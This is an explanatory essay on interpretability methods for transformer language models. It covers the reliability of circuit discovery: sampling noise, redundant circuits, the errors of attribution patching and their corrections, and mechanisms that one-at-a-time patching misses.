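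Li and Subramani measured specificity by how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. The usual test checks whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing random components, and a circuit can pass it just by containing parts that every task needs. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the components that belonged only to its circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

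Circuits made of single MLP neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few neurons recurred across prompts. The shared circuit covered about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's neurons, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for whole components. So whether a circuit looks stable or specific depends partly on the size of its parts.

### Sampling noise

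Two runs with identical settings can still give different results if they use different prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP, the fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5 per cent of the mean. That is precise enough for a connection with a large effect, but connections near the cutoff can still be included in the circuit on one run and left out on another. The variation between prompts also partly reflects real differences in the model's behaviour, since it may use a connection in some sentences and not in others.

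Méloux and colleagues measured how much the final circuits vary by repeating the search 100 times with bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the old one with repetition. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less even though they also bring sampling noise, and the three figures may not be strictly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap overlap is above 0.8.

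Changing the method changed the circuits much more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings for the greater-than task produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.086 (three shared connections). Their answers differed from the full model's on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts, so neither was clearly better. For IOI, two circuits of 6 and 9 connections shared only one, but both gave a different answer from the model on 69 per cent of prompts. Since neither circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well, their small overlap is little evidence about whether the model has two ways to do the task.

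### Tests for unnecessary parts

Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, which the IOI and greater-than circuits failed, give more detail about what is wrong with a circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing a connection from them. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no greater effect than removing one from the random paths.

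A circuit passes the equivalence test when the data show no significant difference, and the independence test when they show no significant dependence. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a circuit would pass despite a real difference or dependence, so failing either test is more informative than passing it. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test.

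The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss. Some of these connections may do nothing and others may have substitutes, but the minimality test doesn't distinguish between them. It would probably classify connections to several of the backup heads as unnecessary.

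### Different circuits that do the same job

Some disagreements remain even when both circuits work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can each reproduce a small network's behaviour without error. More data can't determine which is *the* circuit, because they all meet the criteria.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in a sequence. After A B C D … A B C, for example, the model should continue with D. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times on each set in each model. The resulting 75 circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher comparing diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens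 differently.

They tested this by running each circuit on the other bands. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and the connections common to most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The procedure detected the difference in the six models where ablations had already shown that the rules used different components.

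This is consistent with redundancy, where several connections can substitute for one another and small differences in the data determine which ones a greedy search keeps. But if the common connections are almost sufficient, some of the others may be unnecessary. Establishing redundancy would require finding a positive cross-interaction between the alternatives.

The result also depended on the kind of test. When the experimenters kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections ACDC had selected, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. This looser test hides differences between circuits because it restores many connections that the search rejected. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used *MIB*, the benchmark counts a component as equivalent to all of its outgoing connections, so the measured size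 of such a circuit at least includes them.

### What a replication can detect

These disagreements have three sources, and they respond differently when someone repeats the experiment:

| Source of disagreement | New prompts, same settings | Many more prompts, same settings | Different settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the studies measure different quantities | no disagreement | no disagreement | results differ |
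| sampling noise | results differ | results converge | results differ by chance |
| redundancy in the model | results may differ | may settle on one of several working circuits | may find another working circuit |

Replication detects sampling noise well. Repeating a search on new prompts shows how much the circuit changes, and using a larger dataset shows whether that variation shrinks. To detect that two studies measured different quantities, the replicator has to change one setting at a time. Repeating Wang and colleagues' procedure exactly would only have confirmed their figure of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the settings one at a time and showed that 87 per cent and a score above 100 can both be correct for that circuit.

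An exact replication can miss redundancy entirely. ACDC keeps only one input of an OR gate, and it keeps the same one each time it searches in the same order. The other input shows up only when the order changes, and the two circuits then look like an unstable result until someone runs both and finds that each works.

Agreement between methods has a similar weakness when the methods share a definition. EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP and RelP all score a part by multiplying two things:

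score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · (estimated sensitivity of the output)

The four methods differ only in how they estimate the sensitivity. The first factor is zero for a dormant backup, so all four miss it however good the estimate is, as exact activation patching does. They would miss it on every new dataset, and the circuit would look stable under a bootstrap even though the backup is missing.

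EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP found 9, 9 and 10 of the known IOI heads, which is good evidence that those heads respond to the change of names. It is little evidence that the other components do nothing, because all three methods compare two prompts and would miss the same components. CD-T and IBCircuit need no corrupted prompt, so they don't share this limitation. Their disagreement with the EAP methods could come from components that comparing two prompts misses or from their own errors, and rerunning all five methods on new prompts wouldn't show which.

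## Whether combining methods closes the gaps

Methods that share a definition also share its blind spots, so researchers often recommend combining methods that measure different things. Janiak and colleagues advise using activation patching alongside logit attribution, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching in both directions. The hope is that enough different methods would together find every mechanism. That conclusion needs three premises:

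1. Whenever one method misses a mechanism, another method detects it.
2. When two methods disagree, further tests can establish why.
3. Researchers can afford those tests.

All three are true of the gap between activation patching and its fast approximation, attribution patching.

### Errors of approximation

Exact activation patching takes one run of the model per component, and there can be a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, if every MLP neuron at every position is a component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation of gradients that training also uses:

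estimated change in Y = (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

Here a is the component's activation in the clean run and a′ is its activation in the corrupted run. The gradient ∂Y/∂a is the rate at which the output measure Y changes with a. EAP applies the same formula to connections.

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the original activation a to the patched-in activation a′. This assumption fails badly when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives nearly all its weight to one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference between their scores. If x is 6 on the clean prompt, the weight is 0.998 and its gradient is only 0.0025. Patching in a query that changes x to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but attribution patching multiplies the change of 12 by 0.0025 and predicts a fall of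 0.03.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for what comes afterwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs.

The second change in AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, corrects an error that arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate that makes the indirect effect 10 per cent too large, at −0.99, gives a total of 0.01. AtP* leaves out the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so the cancellation does not affect all of them. This change is also expected to partly offset the low scores that even exact patching gives to components for which later layers compensate.

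Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then running exact patching on the highest-ranked components to remove false positives. Patching random subsets of the remaining components gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, improve the estimate itself by adding a second-order term. With δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to a,

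change in Y = δ · ∂Y/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The second-order term accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If Y = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change in Y is 8. The gradient at the start is 2, so attribution patching predicts 4, and the second-order term supplies the other 4. Calculating this term takes one more backward pass, because it requires only the product of H and δ, not all of H. H has to describe how the entire rest of the model responds. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750 per cent, which was larger than the error with no correction.

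The size of the new term relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∂Y/∂a|

In the example, R is 1, which indicates that the correction is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off, so a flag is a reason to recheck a component, not to discard it.

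A single correction can overshoot if the activation moves a long way. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces their bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². They measured the error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
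|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Five steps cut the error by 82 per cent on the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B, but by far less on factual recall. A researcher can always resolve doubt about a component by patching it exactly, so the remaining error depends only on how much computing time they are willing to use.

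Many of attribution patching's errors on a given prompt have the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore patch a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same running time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent, without any exact measurement on the new prompts.

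These corrections bring the estimates closer to activation patching, which serves as the ground truth. Head 4.11 of the IOI circuit, for example, ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, and Zhang and Wang's correction moves it up to 12th. But even a perfect estimate misses everything that activation patching misses, such as the dormant backup in the earlier toy model. Zhang and Wang also leave out the terms that describe how two components interact when patched together, because these don't affect the scores of single components. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores for isolated components do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components is faithful.

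Gong and colleagues' results show that a more accurate estimate does little to close this kind of gap. In the intact GPT-2 small, AtP* identified the backup heads with an AUC of only 0.665. When they computed AtP* with and without the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose to 0.938. Conditional co-ablation, which measures the effects exactly, reached 0.941, so nearly all of the improvement came from removing the name movers.

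### Learning from disagreements

Noising and denoising measure different quantities, so combining them can recover mechanisms that one alone misses. Chen and colleagues' combined version of ACDC scores each edge by adding the effect of corrupting it in the clean run to the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run. An input to an AND gate scores 1 + 0 and an input to an OR gate scores 0 + 1, so a search on the sum keeps both. EAP adds its two gradient estimates in the same way. Edge pruning, which trains a mask to select which edges to keep, averages the masks from two separate searches.

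Searching in only one direction leaves inputs out because a circuit without them can already meet the goal. A circuit can reproduce the model's output with only one input from each OR gate. If the goal is instead to destroy the behaviour by removing the circuit, the circuit needs only one input from each AND gate.

The combined search improved the circuits in GPT-2 small. On three tasks, removing a combined circuit did noticeably more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, which should detect no OR inputs by noising. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two noising circuits differed in more edges than two combined circuits did, by an average of 21.8 edges for ACDC, 89.6 for edge pruning and 4.7 for EAP.

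The combined circuits from ACDC and edge pruning were no better than the noising circuits at reproducing the model's output. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

Chen and colleagues label the gates by comparing the two circuits, and they keep the same number of edges from each search so that fewer ADDER edges are missing from one circuit and mislabelled. But the circuits should be the same size only if the model has as many AND edges as OR edges. In a model with 50 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 40 ADDER edges, noising should keep 90 edges and denoising 50, so forcing the two circuits to be the same size would create errors.

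Two circuits of equal size always produce equal numbers of AND and OR labels, whatever the model contains. Chen and colleagues report that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, but the match between AND and OR may come from the procedure.

A disagreement between logit attribution and noising has more possible causes. Suppose a component has a logit attribution of 2 and a noising effect of 0.6. At least four explanations fit, but they make different predictions:

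| Explanation | Further test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The component writes much the same vector on both prompts | calculate its logit attribution on the corrupted prompt | about 1.4 |
| Later components erase part of its output | measure what they write in the intact model | they already oppose it |
| Backups compensate for the patch | measure what they write before and after the patch | little before, more afterwards |
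| The final normalisation compensates | freeze the normalisation factor and patch again | an effect close to 2 |

Several explanations can be partly right at once, and the tests then show how much of the missing 1.4 each one accounts for. Gong and colleagues separated two of the causes in this way. When they froze the normalisation factors, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance after the name movers were removed, so normalisation caused only a small part of that growth. Other heads' growth shrank much more, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

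So it is reasonable to think that further tests can explain a disagreement, at least when researchers already know the likely causes. Simply averaging the methods' scores throws this information away. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried averaging on three combinations of model and task from the *MIB* benchmark. On the private test set, the average results were as follows:

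| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three methods brought no overall gain, perhaps because they all approximate the same quantity. Adding edge pruning raised the CPR, but edge pruning alone accounts for most of that increase. The CMD did not improve, so the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly without behaving more like the model. Mondorf and colleagues' conclusion that combining complementary methods gives consistent improvements is too strong for these results.

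### Three components that score zero on every test

Researchers look for a cause only when two methods disagree, but one can construct a mechanism for which all the methods give the same wrong answer.

Let components A, B and C each be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. None of them writes anything in the direction of the answer. A later unit M reads all three and adds 1 to the logit difference if at least two of them are on. Two ordinary MLP neurons can do this:

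M = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s = A + B + C

If we corrupt A in the clean run, B and C are still on and the output stays at 1. If we restore A in the corrupted run, only one component is on and the output stays at 0. The scores are:

| Test | A, B or C alone | Any two of them together | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
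| Path patching, direct route to the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Path patching, route through M | 0 | 1 | |

A researcher who tests one component at a time would find M but miss A, B and C, although M depends entirely on them. Attribution patching also gives zero for all three, with or without the second-order correction, because M's output is flat around both s = 3 and s = 0. Reporting the interaction between A and the rest of the model doesn't help either, because it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

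ACDC does somewhat better because it leaves each rejected edge corrupted while it tests the next. After it rejects A, corrupting either B or C switches M off, so it keeps both. A denoising search in the same order also rejects A and keeps B and C. The combined method therefore still misses A, and it labels B and C as inputs to an ADDER because both searches found them.

This example is invented, so it doesn't show how often language models contain such units. In a real model the individual effects would rarely be exactly zero, but they could easily fall below the threshold for inclusion. The example does show that logit attribution and patching one component or path at a time can all miss the same thing.

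Methods that change many components at once can detect A. Kramár and colleagues' random subsets are one example. The experimenter corrupts random sets of components and compares the average damage when A is in the set with the average damage when it is not. If each component enters the set with probability p, the difference for A is

[1 − (1 − p)²] − p² = 2p(1 − p)

which is 0.18 for p = 0.1. Kramár and colleagues would count this as bias, since they are trying to estimate A's effect on its own, and that is zero. EAP-IG should also detect A, because it averages gradients while the whole prompt moves gradually from corrupted to clean. If A, B and C rise together, M responds during the middle third of the way and each of them scores ⅓.

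Random replacement can also miss effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function of three bits that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Ordinary noising detects every bit on a clean prompt of 1, 1, 1 and a corrupted prompt of 0, 0, 0, because changing any one bit changes the answer. The paper instead fills in the missing bits at random, so knowing one or two bits reveals nothing about the answer. The expected squared error stays at ½ until all three are known, when it falls to 0. Some standard measures of interaction give every pair of bits a score of zero. Others give each pair ¼ or −¼, which spreads a three-way effect over pairs that have no effect on their own.

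### The cost of testing sets

Testing every pair would reveal A, B and C, but whatever set size researchers stop at, some mechanisms can be detected only by testing larger sets. For example, if a unit needs at least three of five components to be on, corrupting any two still leaves three on, and restoring any two is not enough to activate it, so every test of one or two components shows no effect. More generally, if a unit needs at least k of 2k − 1 components, corrupting or restoring fewer than k of them has no effect.

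The effects of all single components and pairs also don't determine the effect of a larger group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula for joint effects contains a separate term for every group. In the example with A, B and C, the single effects are 0 and each of the three pairs contributes 1, which suggests a joint effect of 3. The actual effect of corrupting all three is 1, so the term for the triple is −2.

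The number of sets grows quickly with their size:

| Heads patched together | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| 3 | 487,344 | 178 million |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 45.5 billion |

Each set of components needs one run per pair of prompts, or two to test both directions. At a thousand runs per second and with 1,000 pairs of prompts, noising all the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take about three hours. All the triples would take almost six days, and all the groups of four more than six months. Testing all the pairs is therefore practical in a small model, but the search soon takes too long with larger sets, larger models or smaller components such as neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider an exact search intractable for current models.

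Aghilar and colleagues measure how much each component helps in every possible context, which requires testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n components. They did this for ten heads in the IOI task, which required 1,024 subsets. All 144 heads would require about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only some of the contexts can show that a component is harmful in one of them, but not that it helps in every context.

Assuming that only a few interactions are large can reduce the number of evaluations needed. *ProxySPEX* (2025) makes this assumption to find interactions between attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on history questions with different sets of heads set to zero. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect in deeper layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such experiments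 used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers. Three layers contain 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, so an exhaustive search would need far more evaluations for triples or larger sets. But a search within three layers can't find interactions between heads in distant layers. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, it would never test a duplicate-token head in layer 0 together with an S-inhibition head in layer 8.

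*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* argues that finding the heads a model needs for a particular skill doesn't require modelling interactions, which its own method ignores. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, the method found five heads for mathematics that were about as important as the five *ProxySPEX* found with 500 evaluations in three layers. This supports the argument for finding a few heads whose removal does a lot of damage, but it doesn't show that the method would find heads with good substitutes, which do little damage when removed.

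Removing a known set of components before scoring the candidates, as Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation does, makes the computation proportional to the number of candidates. Each candidate's score then includes its interactions of every order with the removed set. In the example, corrupting A first raises the noising effects of B and C from 0 to 1, so one more pass over the components would find both.

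It is hard to know which component to remove, because A scored zero on every test. Removing each of the 144 heads in turn amounts to testing every pair. With five components and a threshold of three, removing one component reveals nothing, so the researcher would already need to know two of the five.

A researcher can first check whether patching inputs one at a time has missed anything. Corrupting all of M's inputs at once lowers the output by 1, but the effects of the single inputs add up to 0, so something was missed. The researcher could then corrupt half of the inputs at a time to narrow the search, or test pairs only among the heads that M reads from. Twenty such heads form only 190 pairs. The initial check takes very little compute, but it can fail if the inputs have opposing effects that cancel when they are patched together.

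### What the methods have in common

Even testing every set of components would leave some undetected, because combined tests normally use the same output measure, component list and prompts.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't detect a head that directly raises both names' logits equally, and testing the head together with others doesn't help if their outputs simply add. Kramár and colleagues instead use the log probability of the right answer, partly because comparing it with one chosen wrong answer may mean little when several continuations are plausible. That measure would detect the head, but it would no longer show whether a component helps the model choose between the two names.

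The choice of components matters just as much. If A, B and C are three heads in the same layer, patching the whole attention layer as one component has an effect of 1, which the separate patches miss. But a coarser division can also hide effects. A head might carry two signals, one adding 1 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 1, and every test of the whole head would then give zero. Separating the signals requires patching directions within the head, but the chosen direction may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

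Combining methods can still miss a component that matters on only a few prompts, if every method averages over the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of the IOI task with six names, which gives 120 pairs of prompts, and in a few cases they saw components that responded to only one name. Suppose a head adds 1.2 to the output measure when the right answer is "Mary" and nothing otherwise. "Mary" is the answer in 20 of the 120 pairs, so the head's average effect is 0.2, and it may rank below heads that add 0.3 every time. Noising, denoising and path patching would all average over the same 120 pairs. Adding more sentences with the same six names would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not raise it.
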